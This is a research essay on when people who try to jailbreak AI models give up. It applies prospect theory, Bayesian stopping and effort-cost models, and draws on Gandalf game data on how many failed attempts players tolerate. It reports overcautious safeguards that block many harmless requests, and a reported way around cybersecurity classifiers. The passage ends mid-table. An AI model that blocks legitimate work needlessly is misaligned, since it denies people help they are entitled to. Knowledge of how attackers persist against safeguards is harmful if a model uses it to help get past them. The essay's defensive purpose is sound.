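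In practice, a cautious provider blocks more kinds of requests, including some from legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. After an update in August, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic justified the broad block by the possibility of a catastrophe, which would be a reason for caution even if most attackers gave up quickly.

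Anthropic also tightened its cybersecurity safeguards in June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around them. The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, the technique only unlocked routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

Extra layers of protection can also block harmless requests without stopping any attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an added instruction meant to make the model more willing to refuse. It blocked nothing harmful in the tests, but 39% of a set of harmless requests went unanswered with it, compared with 8% for the model alone.

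Error rates on ordinary traffic can be far lower, but they apply to many more people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. If all of that traffic were harmless, ten million requests would produce 5,000 mistaken blocks at the lower rate and 38,000 at the higher one.

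Caution also creates unnecessary review. In one version of these classifiers, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to a second, which the researchers had set to flag about 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Roughly 99 in 100 of the second checks would find nothing to block. These checks are automated and fairly cheap, but human review is more expensive. If staff spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 accounts with ten refusals, they would need about 1,700 hours. If 30% of those users were not going to try again anyway, about 500 of those hours would be spent on them. A provider worried about biological weapons might accept that, because missing one attacker could be disastrous. For less serious misuse, it could save time by first reviewing the accounts most likely to continue, but that would require a forecast of who will stop.

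## What prospect theory predicts about when people stop

Prospect theory can predict that a person will never start, will quit after the first loss, or will continue until something forces them to stop. The prediction depends on which part of the theory has the strongest effect and on whether people foresee their own changes of mind. A defender who considers only the resources an attack requires assumes that each attacker has a fixed amount to spend, but under prospect theory, failure can make an attacker more or less likely to continue.

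### Three parts that pull in different directions

If loss aversion is the only part of prospect theory at work and λ is 2.25, someone at their reference point values winning $10 at 10 and losing $10 at −22.5. A coin toss between the two is worth −6.25 to them on average, so they refuse it. If they are already playing and judge each toss afresh, they stop.

Loss aversion has this effect only near the reference point. Someone who is $40 down and measures losses from the start of the evening will be either $30 or $50 down after the next toss. Every possible outcome, including stopping now, is a loss, and λ multiplies all of them equally, so it doesn't affect whether they stop.

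Whether someone who is losing stops depends on the curve of the value function. Each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before, which favours chasing losses. With the standard exponent of 0.88, a person who is $10 down values stopping at about −17.1. They value a coin toss that will either wipe out the loss or double it at about −15.7, so the theory predicts that they will take the toss.

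Probability weighting makes one more long shot more attractive. A $1 bet on a single number in French roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of winning $35, and loses about three cents on average. With prospect theory's standard parameter values, that 2.7% chance is weighted as about 9.5%. After weighting, the possible win is worth 2.18 and the likely loss −2.02, so the theory predicts that even a loss-averse person will place the bet.

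### Barberis's casino

In *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2009), the economist Nicholas Barberis studied what happens when all three parts operate together. In his model, a casino offers up to five coin tosses, each to win or lose $10. The gambler can leave at any point and cares about the total won or lost by then, so the reference point is the money they arrived with. Barberis chose it because people ask a friend back from a casino how much they won that night, rather than in each game or over the whole year.

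One of the worked examples has a gambler with an almost straight value function (an exponent of 0.95), mild loss aversion (λ = 1.5) and strong probability weighting (γ = 0.5). If the $10 stake counts as one unit, a single toss is worth −0.18 to this gambler, who would refuse it. But the gambler can also plan to keep playing while ahead and to leave on falling behind or returning to even. This plan has a 50% chance of losing $10, a 31% chance of breaking even and a 19% chance of a gain, which could reach $50. It still earns nothing on average, but it limits the loss and keeps a small chance of a large win, which the gambler overweights. The plan is worth +0.34, so the gambler starts playing.

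The gambler would not follow this plan once play begins. Before the first toss, the gambler treats the chance of winning five in a row, about 3%, as if it were 13%. After four wins, the gambler treats the 50% chance of winning the fifth as if it were only 35%, and so would take the $40 and leave.

The change is larger on the losing side. Before the first toss, heavy losses are unlikely, so the gambler overweights them and plans to avoid them. After a loss or two, heavy losses are more likely, and the curve of the value function makes a chance to recover attractive. The gambler therefore stays until closing time when losing and leaves early when winning, roughly the opposite of the plan.

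Barberis calculated how gamblers would behave under 8,000 combinations of the three parameters. A naive gambler, who does not foresee abandoning their plan, enters the casino in 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of these, the gambler plans to leave sooner when losing than when winning, but always does roughly the reverse. In the other 792, the gambler plans from the start to stay longer when losing, but most of these combinations are far from the standard parameter values.

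With the standard values, the gambler stays out of a casino that offers five tosses but is willing to enter one that offers at least 26, because more tosses allow a longer winning streak.

Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, found a faster way to solve the model, which let them study longer games. They also allowed gamblers to use a coin or a phone app to help decide whether to leave. The table shows their results for ten tosses with λ at 1.5.

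| Value function | Probability weighting | Plan on arrival | What a naive gambler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight (0.95) | Strong (0.5) | Leave when losing, play on when winning | The reverse |
| Strongly curved (0.5) | Weak (0.95) | Leave when winning, play on when losing | Almost exactly as planned |
| Strongly curved (0.5) | Strong (0.5) | Leave when losing, and sometimes when winning | Leaves when winning, plays on when losing |
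| Almost straight (0.95) | Weak (0.95) | Stay out | Stays out |

The gamblers' plans differ, but every naive gambler who enters ends up chasing losses. When the researchers raised the loss aversion parameter, λ, to 3, three of the four gamblers stayed out. In this model, loss aversion affects whether people start gambling more than when they stop.

### The never-stopping theorem

Ebert and Strack proved a stronger result for a gambler with no closing time. Their naive agent looks at every moment for the best plan from here on, assumes that they will stick to it, and plays on if any plan is better than leaving. (*General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) defines naive behaviour in the same way.) The theorem is that this agent never stops, provided that probability weighting is stronger than loss aversion and the game always allows small, lopsided gambles.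 A sufficient condition for the first requirement is

min{w₊′(0), w₋′(1)} > λ

Here w₊′(0) is the slope of the weighting function for gains at a probability of zero, which measures how much people overweight an extremely unlikely gain. Similarly, w₋′(1) is the slope of the weighting function for losses at a probability of one, which measures how much they underweight an almost certain loss. Both slopes must exceed λ. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions become infinitely steep at both ends, so they meet this condition for any finite λ, including 2.25.

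The proof first shows that, at any level of wealth, the agent strictly prefers some small lottery that earns nothing on average to not gambling. This lottery has a high chance of a tiny loss and a low chance of a larger gain. Because the preference is strict, the agent would also accept slightly worse odds.

A gambler can build such a lottery from the ordinary ups and downs of a game by choosing two thresholds at which to stop. Suppose a gambler with $100 plays a fair game for very small stakes and plans to leave on reaching either $99 or $149. The chance of reaching $149 first must be 1 in 50, because the average result of a fair game must be $100. With the standard values, a 2% chance of winning $49 is worth 2.49 and a 98% chance of losing $1 is worth −2.06, so the gambler plays.

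The gambler will probably fall to $99 and should then leave. But if they now measure gains and losses from $99, a new plan to stop at $98 or $148 looks just as good as the old one did, and they play on. They would also make a new plan if they reached $149. Ebert and Strack sum up the agent's reasoning as "If I lose just a little bit more, I will stop". The theorem holds even if the reference point does not move, because a suitable pair of thresholds exists for any reference point.

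With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2%, so the gain does not have to be extremely rare.

The theorem also applies to games that lose money on average, no matter how quickly. If the thresholds are close enough together, which one the gambler reaches first depends more on luck than on the trend. A naive gambler in a casino with bad odds therefore plays until bankruptcy. Expected utility theory does not predict this even for people who love risk, because nearly all of them would leave a game with large enough average losses and small enough swings.

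Ebert and Strack do not think people behave like this. They present the theorem as a problem for prospect theory, because assumptions that economists commonly make lead to a prediction that is plainly too extreme. Knowing which assumption fails would help forecast when jailbreak attempts will stop.

### Ways to avoid the conclusion

#### Awareness

A gambler may know that they will be tempted to abandon their plan. If they have no way to hold themselves to it, they work backwards from the last toss, realise that they will chase losses, and usually refuse to start. In Barberis's calculations, this gambler enters the casino for only 753 of the 8,000 combinations.

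Awareness mainly keeps people from starting to gamble. An aware gambler who is behind at the last toss still takes the bet, because they face the same choice as a naive one. Hu and colleagues proved that aware gamblers never stop later than naive ones, but the two may stop at the same time.

Gamblers who can commit to a plan do better. They enter as often as naive gamblers but stick to the plan, for instance by bringing little cash and leaving their bank card at home.

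People may learn from experience that they will not stick to their plans for when to stop. In worked examples from *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), a naive strategy turns into the self-aware one after two rounds of revision. Barberis is less optimistic. Gamblers may learn after many casino visits that they will be tempted, but people often still believe they will resist next time.

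#### No small, lopsided gambles

The theorem applies only if a suitable gamble is always available. In the five-toss casino, a gambler can create a small chance of a large win only by planning for a winning streak, which is impossible with one toss left. High-stakes blackjack has a similar limitation, because the odds are nearly even and the stake on each hand is too large for a small gamble.

But when Ebert and Strack replaced the coin tosses with roulette bets on a single number, they found that a gambler with the standard values never stops, however short or long the game, because even the last bet offers a rare large win.

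#### Randomised strategies

According to Hu and colleagues, Henderson, Hobson and Tse showed in 2017 that a naive gambler who can let a coin toss decide whether to leave may stop after all. Under prospect theory, a random choice between leaving and staying can be worth more to the gambler than either option alone. If the best plan begins with such a toss, a naive gambler tosses the coin at once and sometimes leaves.

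People do sometimes choose at random. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, some participants paid for a coin flip to decide for them. But being able to randomise can also lead people to start gambling. With the standard values, a gambler who would otherwise enter a casino only if it offered many tosses will enter one that offers a single toss, if they can flip a coin to decide whether to play it.

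#### A finite horizon

A fixed closing time does not make a losing gambler leave any sooner. Hu and colleagues argue that a gambler who is ahead with one toss left should leave, because the value function flattens out over gains. A gambler who is behind plays, because losing another dollar would hurt less than recovering one would help. Someone who would play with one toss left will also play with more left. In their calculations for games of up to 20 tosses, naive gamblers who entered never stopped while behind.

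#### Unfavourable odds

Most of these models assume fair bets, but real casinos take a cut. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, modelled gamblers whose $1 bets are each more likely to lose than to win. In one example, a gambler who has just won the first bet has a 27% probability of leaving if the odds are even, and 58% if the chance of winning each bet is 49%. If that chance is one in three, the same gambler never starts playing.

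With the standard values, Hu and Zhou report that the gambler stays out if the chance of winning is below 35.6%. (Their general result seems to imply that such a gambler would still play with some probability, because the standard estimates distort chances of gain more than chances of loss.)

These gamblers all stick to their original plan, so the result applies only to people who can commit to one in advance. It also covers only bets that win or lose the same amount, not bets with a small chance of a large prize.

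#### Leaving out probability weighting

Another option is to drop probability weighting and keep the rest of the theory. Ebert and Strack note that this version gives reasonable predictions about when investors sell. But it no longer explains why people take long shots.

### Planned and actual stopping

The prediction that people plan to stop when losing and then do the opposite has good support. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) tested it using online brokerage records and a series of experiments.

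The brokerage had 187,521 traders, who mostly bet on currencies and held a position for a median of 3.6 hours. Whenever they opened a position, they had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close automatically. They could change both limits later or close the position by hand, so the records contain the original plan and every departure from it.

Of the traders, 46% usually planned to accept a smaller loss than gain, 32% usually planned the opposite, and 22% usually set equal limits, which was the default. When a position was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. With borrowed money taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit about 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit about 5.5 points larger than its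 gain limit.

Traders may change their minds for good reasons, such as news about a currency. The experiments, with 2,621 participants in total, ruled out that explanation by using coin tosses with known odds. In the main experiment, Heimer and colleagues offered 295 people the chance to bet 50 cents on a fair toss. One group could bet only once. Another could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third could also bet up to 26 times but first had to set a gain limit and a loss limit, which they could not change.

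Of the people who set binding limits and chose to play, 84% planned to stop sooner when losing than when winning, and their average gain limit was more than three times their loss limit. But the group without limits was over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first toss than after winning it. Luck alone decided the first toss, so differences between cautious and reckless people cannot explain this gap.

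People were also more willing to start when they could play many times than when they could play once, as Barberis's model predicts. Binding limits raised the share who started by another 13 percentage points, which suggests that some people knew they would need limits. But in a further experiment participants could ignore their limits, and most did. They had been just as willing to start as people with binding limits, so many must have overestimated their self-control.

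The reversal was only a tendency, weaker than a strict reading of the model suggests. If everyone had left as soon as they were ahead and otherwise played all 26 tosses, about 84% would have finished with a gain. Among those who played without limits, 48% finished with a gain and 36% with a loss. The experiment also ended at 26 tosses, so it could not show that anyone would play forever.

### How well a jailbreaker fits the model

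Jailbreaking is more like roulette than coin tossing, because each attempt carries a small, nearly certain loss and a small chance of a large gain. The attacker doesn't need a winning streak to create a long shot, so even a short session offers one. The theorem's requirement of small, lopsided gambles is also easy to meet.

Jailbreakers also spend most of their time at a loss. A gambler may be ahead after one toss, but an attacker who has had only refusals has spent effort and gained nothing. Prospect theory models differ least in their predictions for this situation, where they predict that a naive person will keep going. Most people who try to misuse an AI model eventually give up, so the naive version of the theory must be wrong about them in some respect.

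#### What counts as a loss

Nearly all the evidence for prospect theory's parameters comes from choices about money, whereas a manual jailbreak attempt mostly takes time. Attackers may not experience a few minutes of typing as a loss. In that case, loss aversion would not discourage them from trying again, and even a small prize would justify another attempt.

An attacker who values their account would see a ban as a loss. People also overweight small risks, so even a slight chance of a ban could outweigh the appeal of a rare success.

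#### A chance that the attacker must learn

In the casino models, gamblers know the odds. Barberis stresses that probability weighting is not a mistaken belief, since a person can know that the chance is exactly one in a thousand and still give it more weight than that. A jailbreaker who keeps trying may be overweighting a known chance or may be too optimistic about the chance itself, and the two look the same in a record of attempts. Convincing evidence that an approach almost never works should discourage the optimist, but it might not deter an attacker who already knows the odds and overweights them.

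Learning may also weaken probability weighting. Heimer and colleagues mention studies in which people were less sensitive to rare events when they learned the odds from experience than when they read them in a description. An attacker who has seen fifty refusals and no successes may therefore give the chance of success too little weight. That would remove the overweighting of small chances that the never-stopping theorem mainly relies on. But an attacker who has read about other people's successes online also has a description to go on, and nobody seems to have tested whether experience or description matters more in jailbreaking.

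#### Where the attacker counts from

Nobody appears to have measured a jailbreaker's reference point, and a different reference point can reverse the prediction. Suppose an attempt costs $5 of the attacker's time and has a 2% chance of winning a prize worth $150. If the attacker judges this attempt on its own, the possible gain of $145 has a weighted value of about 6.5 and the likely loss of $5 has one of about −8.5, so they don't make the attempt.

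Now suppose the same attacker has already spent $100 worth of time and measures gains and losses from the start of the evening. Stopping means accepting the $100 loss, which is worth −129.5. Another attempt will probably increase the loss to $105, but the theory weights the 98% chance of that as only 91%, and a success would leave the attacker $45 ahead. The attempt is worth −121.3, so they try again. Most of the attempt's appeal is the chance of wiping out the loss, and a higher λ would increase that appeal. Loss aversion therefore keeps this attacker going, although it seemed to be the theory's main reason for stopping early.

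If attackers count gains and losses afresh with each attempt, past failures don't in themselves affect whether they continue, as in expected utility theory. If they add up their losses over a session, they should become more inclined to continue as they fail, at least at first.

A break might reset an attacker's count of failures. Heimer and colleagues describe work by Imas (2016), which found that people take more risk after losses on paper but less after losses they have had to settle. A string of refusals in an open conversation may feel like a loss on paper, because the next message could still recover it. Closing the conversation for the night, or losing the account, might settle the loss. If so, an attacker who has failed twenty times in one sitting would be more likely to try again than one who failed twenty times and has just returned after a night's sleep. But tiredness would make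 the first attacker less likely to continue, and people who return the next day are probably more persistent, so a simple comparison of accounts could not isolate the effect of the break.

A developer could get cleaner evidence from people it pays to test its safeguards. Before each session, it could ask them how many failures they would accept, hold a random half of them to that limit, and measure how far the others went past theirs. The testers would have to give up something by continuing, such as pay for other work, or they would have little reason to stop.

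## Learning, good-enough goals and mental effort, with one jailbreaker worked in numbers

Unlike a gambler who knows the odds, a jailbreaker can learn from failed attempts, because each refusal is evidence that the chance of success is low. A jailbreaker who learns this way will eventually stop, even without the biases in prospect theory. People also stop because they have a good enough answer, or because thinking of another approach has become too much work.

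### Learning from failure

A Bayesian attacker starts with a belief about the chance of success, called a prior, and revises it after each attempt. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what follows from it. After n failures and no successes, the believed chance that the next attempt will work is

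1/(n + 2)

The attacker first expects a 50% chance of success. After ten failures the estimate is 1 in 12, and after fifty it is 1 in 52. It eventually becomes too low to justify another attempt, though it never reaches zero.

An attacker with a different prior can stop much earlier. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) describes a standard problem in which a person chooses repeatedly between a safe payment and an unknown option that either pays out some of the time or never does. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can be jailbroken at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of working. After ten failures, this attacker puts the next attempt's chance of success at 2.6%. If an attempt needs a 2% chance to be worth making, this attacker stops after 14 failures and one with the uniform prior stops after 48, although neither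 is biased.

*Exploration versus exploitation* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) tested how people behave in this problem. People adjusted in the right direction when the unknown option looked more promising or the safe payment rose, but by too little. They also typically gave up on the unknown option earlier than the theory predicts. The paper attributes this to mistaken beliefs about exploration, not risk aversion. An earlier working paper by the same two economists, listed in Woods's *List of Experimental Economics Papers*, found the same early quitting but explained it by risk aversion, slow updating and distorted probabilities. A provider with only a list of refusals will find it even harder to explain when people quit, since these researchers set the odds themselves and still reached two explanations.

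What people hear beforehand also affects how long they keep trying. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan gave people unsolvable water-jar puzzles after telling them accurately how likely a problem was to have a solution. People worked longer when they thought a solution was likelier and when the puzzle had more positions to explore. By analogy, news that someone has jailbroken a model could keep others trying for longer, even if their own methods cannot work.

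Some people may learn too slowly. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, model confirmation bias by making an attacker's new belief a mixture of the old belief and the belief the evidence supports. If the attacker who stopped after 14 failures gives the two equal weight after each failure, they stop after 27 instead. Yang and Zhu chose this equal weighting for a simulation and did not measure it in real attackers.

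A much larger experiment found that people persisted too much rather than too little. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues gave 3,632 people 100 presses of a button that earned a point with an unknown probability. Participants could swap it for a new button at any time without penalty, but could never go back. The best strategy is to abandon a button as soon as its failures equal its successes. People kept about half of the buttons whose failures outnumbered their successes by two, but gave up on nearly all the bad ones before the gap reached five.

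Sukhov and colleagues suggest optimism, sunk-cost bias or neglect of the alternatives as explanations, but their data do not distinguish between these. They also excluded anyone who stayed with a button after it had failed 20 more times than it had succeeded. Excluding them makes sense if they were inattentive, but some of them may have been the most persistent people in the sample.

The two results may be compatible, because the choices were different. Hudja and Woods's players chose whether to give up on their only uncertain option, whereas the button-pressers chose whether to swap one uncertain option for another. A jailbreaker might therefore spend too long on each approach and still abandon the whole effort too early.

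### Good-enough answers

Herbert Simon called stopping at the first good-enough option satisficing. The least a person will accept is their aspiration level, which can fall. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, proposes three rules for when people stop working on a problem. They submit an answer once their confidence in it reaches a standard, which drops the longer they think. They also stop when they reach a time limit. Finally, they give up if their confidence falls below a floor, a rule that is new in this model. Under the first rule, a jailbreaker may accept an answer after an hour that they would have rejected after ten minutes.

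To a provider, this attacker looks much like one who has given up, since the attempts end in both cases. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to read the last answer and judge whether it could have satisfied the attacker.

Ackerman tested the floor in three experiments with 596 people. In the first, students answered multiple-choice word analogies, rated their confidence, and either submitted the answer or opted out. A right answer earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out scored zero. Students opted out of about 13% of the questions. Their confidence averaged 30% in the answers they withheld and 73% in the ones they submitted.

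The confidence floor at which people opted out did not change with time, although Ackerman had considered that they might become less willing to quit after investing more thought, as sunk-cost bias implies, or more willing because they were getting nowhere. Across the experiments, incentives changed how often people opted out but not how confident they were when they did.

This is some evidence against sunk-cost bias, but people spent only 12 to 30 seconds on the average analogy, so they had little effort to feel committed to. They also had to choose an answer before they could opt out, which makes opting out more like rejecting a poor answer than giving up without one. The floor also concerns confidence in an answer already found, whereas a jailbreaker who has received only refusals is judging the next attempt.

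### The cost of thinking

Rewording a request takes concentration as well as time, and people generally avoid hard thinking when they can. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments by Kool and colleagues in which people preferred the less demanding of two tasks even when both took the same amount of time and led to just as many errors. It also cites a study in which people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort.

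Effort-discounting experiments measure how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used a memory task in which people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter a set number of steps back. The task is easy at one step back and hard at four. After practising, people chose between repeating a hard version for $2 and repeating the easiest version for less. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until the two offers seemed equally good.

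On average, 25 young adults valued $2 for the four-step version as much as $0.98 for the easy one, so the extra effort lowered the offer's value by $1.02. Among 25 older adults, it lowered the value by $1.60. Fear of doing badly does not seem to explain this, because pay depended on effort instead of accuracy, and difficulty still mattered after the researchers adjusted for performance. Individuals ranged from always choosing the easy task to always choosing the hard one.

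In the formula for whether to try again, mental effort adds to c, the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attacker writes the first five messages easily but has to work hard for the next five. The rise in c can make the attacker stop even if the chance of success hasn't changed.

*When do we experience effort?* describes and rejects another theory, from Kurzban and colleagues, that effort is how people experience the downsides of continuing a task, especially the opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else they could do with the same mental capacity. An attempt could then feel like more effort without the task getting harder, for example because a friend calls or a less protected model comes out. If the theory is right, a provider would need to know about an attacker's alternatives as well as its own safeguards to predict when the attacker will stop.

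### When the effort is the attraction

Some people like hard problems. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some occasionally chose the harder one, especially for a larger reward. Westbrook and colleagues found that people who say they enjoy thinking demanded less money to do the hard memory task, though that enjoyment explained only about 10% of the variation. In *Impasse-driven problem solving*, Ross and Arfini (2024) tried to explain why puzzle and gaming enthusiasts seek out the seemingly unpleasant experience of being stuck.

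In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 early jailbreakers, who tried to make language models misbehave. Most did it for fun, and many out of curiosity. Many also worried about the harm that untested models could do, and some did it for their jobs or for attention online. One described starting with no particular plan and getting "trapped for an hour or two".

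Most people who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Inie and colleagues note that many of these tasks had no clear end point, so people stopped when the output was "good enough". This stopping rule is called satisficing, and even someone who started for pleasure could follow it.

We can learn little about criminals from these interviews, because the researchers approached people who were active in public discussions in December 2022 and January 2023, and all of them said they meant no harm. But hobbyists matter to a provider because others can use the jailbreaks they publish. Stronger safeguards also make the work more tedious for a criminal who only wants the output, but perhaps more interesting for a hobbyist who wants a challenge.

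### Illustration: one jailbreaker in numbers

The following example applies several of these models to the same attacker, using invented numbers. The prize is worth 100, each attempt costs 1, and each carries a 2% risk of a ban, which counts as a loss of 50. The attacker starts with the uniform prior, so after n failures the attacker believes the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

An expected-value attacker tries again if

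100/(n + 2) > 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2

After 47 failures the left side is 2.04, so the attacker makes a 48th attempt. If that fails too, both sides equal 2 and the attacker has nothing to gain from a 49th.

This calculation looks only one attempt ahead, but planning further would not change the answer. If the next attempt is worth making by itself, the attacker should make it, because they can always stop afterwards. If it isn't, planning several more would not help, because each failure lowers the chance of success while the cost per attempt stays the same. Mathematicians call such a problem monotone, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the proof for problems with a fixed last step. Without a fixed last step, the proof needs an extra condition, which holds here because the prize is limited and the costs keep adding up. Looking one step ahead could give the wrong answer if the attacker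 could learn from failures how to do better, or if a weaker model might be released soon.

If the attacker has standard loss aversion, the cost and the ban weigh 2.25 times as much. The right side then rises from 2 to 4.5, and the attacker stops after 21 attempts.

Adding the standard probability weighting from prospect theory makes the attacker more persistent again. For simplicity, the attacker judges the prize, the cost and the ban separately, and the value function is a straight line apart from loss aversion. The 2% risk of a ban counts as about 6.2%, which raises the right side to 2.25 × (1 + 3.12), or about 9.27. But the weighting also inflates the small chance of success. After 37 failures, the believed chance of 2.6% counts as slightly more than 9.27%, so the attacker makes a 38th attempt before stopping.

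Sunk-cost bias has the largest effect. Under the rule from the GAMBiT hacking experiments, an attacker accepts an expected loss of up to a certain fraction of what they have already spent. Suppose they count 2 as spent on each attempt, including the expected loss from the ban. With a fraction of 0.25%, they make 57 attempts, and with 0.5% they make 85. Above about 0.51%, they never choose to stop, because the loss they accept grows faster than their prospects worsen. If they count only the 1 spent on the attempt itself, which may be more natural for someone who has not been banned, the limit is about 1%.

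Enjoyment can also keep an attacker trying, even without any bias. An attacker who gets pleasure worth 1 from each attempt makes 98 attempts, and one who gets pleasure worth 2 or more has no reason to stop.

A provider would often ban the attacker before seeing these stopping points. With a 2% risk of a ban on each attempt, someone who keeps failing has a 62% chance of being banned within 48 attempts.

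### What would tell the models apart

Suppose a provider sees an attacker stop after 21 failures. Standard loss aversion would explain it, but so would other causes. An unbiased attacker would stop at the same point if they found the work tedious and put the effort of each attempt at 3.5 instead of 1. So would an unbiased attacker who was more pessimistic at the start and believed the first attempt had a 1 in 29 chance of success, falling to 1 in 30 after one failure and so on. Someone who gives up when the chance drops below 4.5% would also make 21 attempts. This is an identification problem, meaning that different causes produce the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot show which one made the attacker stop.

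Changing the attacker's circumstances can distinguish between many of the explanations. The table shows how many attempts each attacker makes before stopping, if every attempt fails and the attacker isn't banned.

| Attacker | Original example | No risk of a ban | Prize doubled to 200 | Cost per attempt doubled to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 48 | 98 | 98 | 32 |
| Loss aversion | 21 | 43 | 43 | 13 |
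| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 38 | About 470 | 135 | 24 |
| Unbiased but pessimistic (1 in 29 at first) | 21 | 71 | 71 | 5 |
| Gives up below a 4.5% chance | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Unbiased, enjoys each attempt (worth 1) | 98 | Never stops | 198 | 48 |

Removing the ban risk is the best test for probability weighting. It roughly doubles the number of attempts for the first two attackers but multiplies it by about 12 for the third, who had treated a 2% risk as three times as large. The figure of 470 is not a serious forecast, because the weighting formula is unreliable for chances as small as the roughly 0.2% used here. Still, a much larger increase than the expected-value model predicts would suggest probability weighting.

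The fixed-floor attacker doesn't respond to any of the changes. The pessimist responds more strongly than the loss-averse attacker, although both made 21 attempts before the changes. Doubling the effort each attempt takes cuts the pessimist's total to 5, because their estimate of the chance of success starts low and falls slowly.

None of the three changes would show whether an attacker is loss-averse or just values the prize less. Multiplying every cost by 2.25 has the same effect as dividing the prize by 2.25, so an unbiased attacker who values the prize at 44.4 would match the loss-averse one in every column. A developer could tell the two types apart among its paid testers by offering a cash bonus worth 100 for success, on top of whatever else they get from it. The loss-averse tester would then make 43 attempts, and the one who values the original prize less would make 71.

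To detect sunk-cost bias, the developer would need to change what attackers have already spent without changing the attempts still ahead of them. It could raise the cost of only the first ten attempts from 1 to 3 each. The first three attackers in the table would stop after the same number of attempts as before. The attacker with a sunk-cost fraction of 0.5%, who stopped after 85 attempts before the change, would never stop.

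Real people would give less tidy results, because they differ in their priors, their prizes and how much they enjoy the work, and one person may have several biases at once. Random assignment would help by spreading these differences evenly across the groups. A developer can do this fairly easily with testers, because it sets their prize. With real attackers, it could vary the delay before each response or the risk of a ban, but it would not know how much they valued the prize, and a change in the ban risk would affect only those who noticed it.

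## What records of jailbreak attempts show about persistence

Records of real jailbreak attempts come from online games, public chat logs and paid contests. Most show how hard a model was to break, but few show when people gave up, because the organisers were testing safeguards and had little reason to ask.

### People who were free to leave

The best public evidence on quitting comes from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. Nobody pays or punishes the players, and they can stop at any time. More than a million people have played it for a combined time of over 25 years, or roughly 13 minutes each.

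In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a randomised experiment for five weeks in late 2024, collecting 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The game gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a tool that summarised text, or a chatbot limited to one topic. Players moved through up to six levels and had to enter the password to reach the next one. A session covered a player's time on one level and ended when the player won or stopped playing, so the data record quitting directly.

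The researchers did not publish a quitting rate, but their totals allow a rough estimate. If nearly every player quit exactly once, about 20,800 of the 36,286 sessions ended in a win, about 15,500 ended in a quit, and about 259,000 prompts failed. That is one quit for every 17 failures, or a quitting rate of about 6% per failure.

A similar calculation works for a single level. Suppose players win a share S of the sessions, and the winners send A prompts on average. If the chances of winning and of quitting stay the same throughout the level, quitters also send A prompts on average. The average player then fails A − S times and quits 1 − S times, so the quitting rate is

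(1 − S) / (A − S)

The table applies this formula to players who faced GPT-3.5 as a general chatbot.

| Protection | Sessions that ended in quitting | Prompts per win | Estimated quitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.4 | 20% |
| Short instruction to keep the secret | 21% | 4.3 | 6% |
| Word filter | 52% | 21.1 | 2.5% |
| Second model checking for leaks | 15% | 4.4 | 4% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 82% | 28.2 | 3% |

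Everyone played the first two levels in the order shown and the other three in random order. The table omits the final level, which combined all the protections, because the published figures for it conflict. The true rates will be higher if quitters gave up after fewer prompts than winners needed.

At the first level, the model would give the password to anyone who asked. Pfister and colleagues think the people who quit there had misunderstood the game or lost interest. Those who stayed were much less likely to quit after any one failure, even though the later levels were harder.

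Because the game assigned the models at random, its second level also helps test whether worse odds make people quit sooner. Among players with the single-topic chatbot, the same calculation gives each prompt about a 14% chance of winning against GPT-3.5 and less than 3% against GPT-4o-mini. The estimated quitting rates were nearly the same, at 9% and 7%. Even so, 73% of players failed to beat GPT-4o-mini, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5, mostly because they had to get through more failures. The similar quitting rates make sense if players can't see the odds and one refusal looks much like another. A stronger safeguard may therefore stop more people without making them less patient.

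### Why the quitting rate falls even if nobody changes

The falling quitting rates in Gandalf could mean that players became more committed as they went on, as sunk-cost bias would predict, but a quitting rate can also fall without any individual player changing.

Suppose 90% of attackers quit with probability 0.5 after each failure, and the other 10% quit with probability 0.01. Neither group learns anything, gets tired or becomes more stubborn, and nobody succeeds.

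| Attempt | Attackers still trying | Share of them who are persistent | Quitting rate after this failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 10% | 45% |
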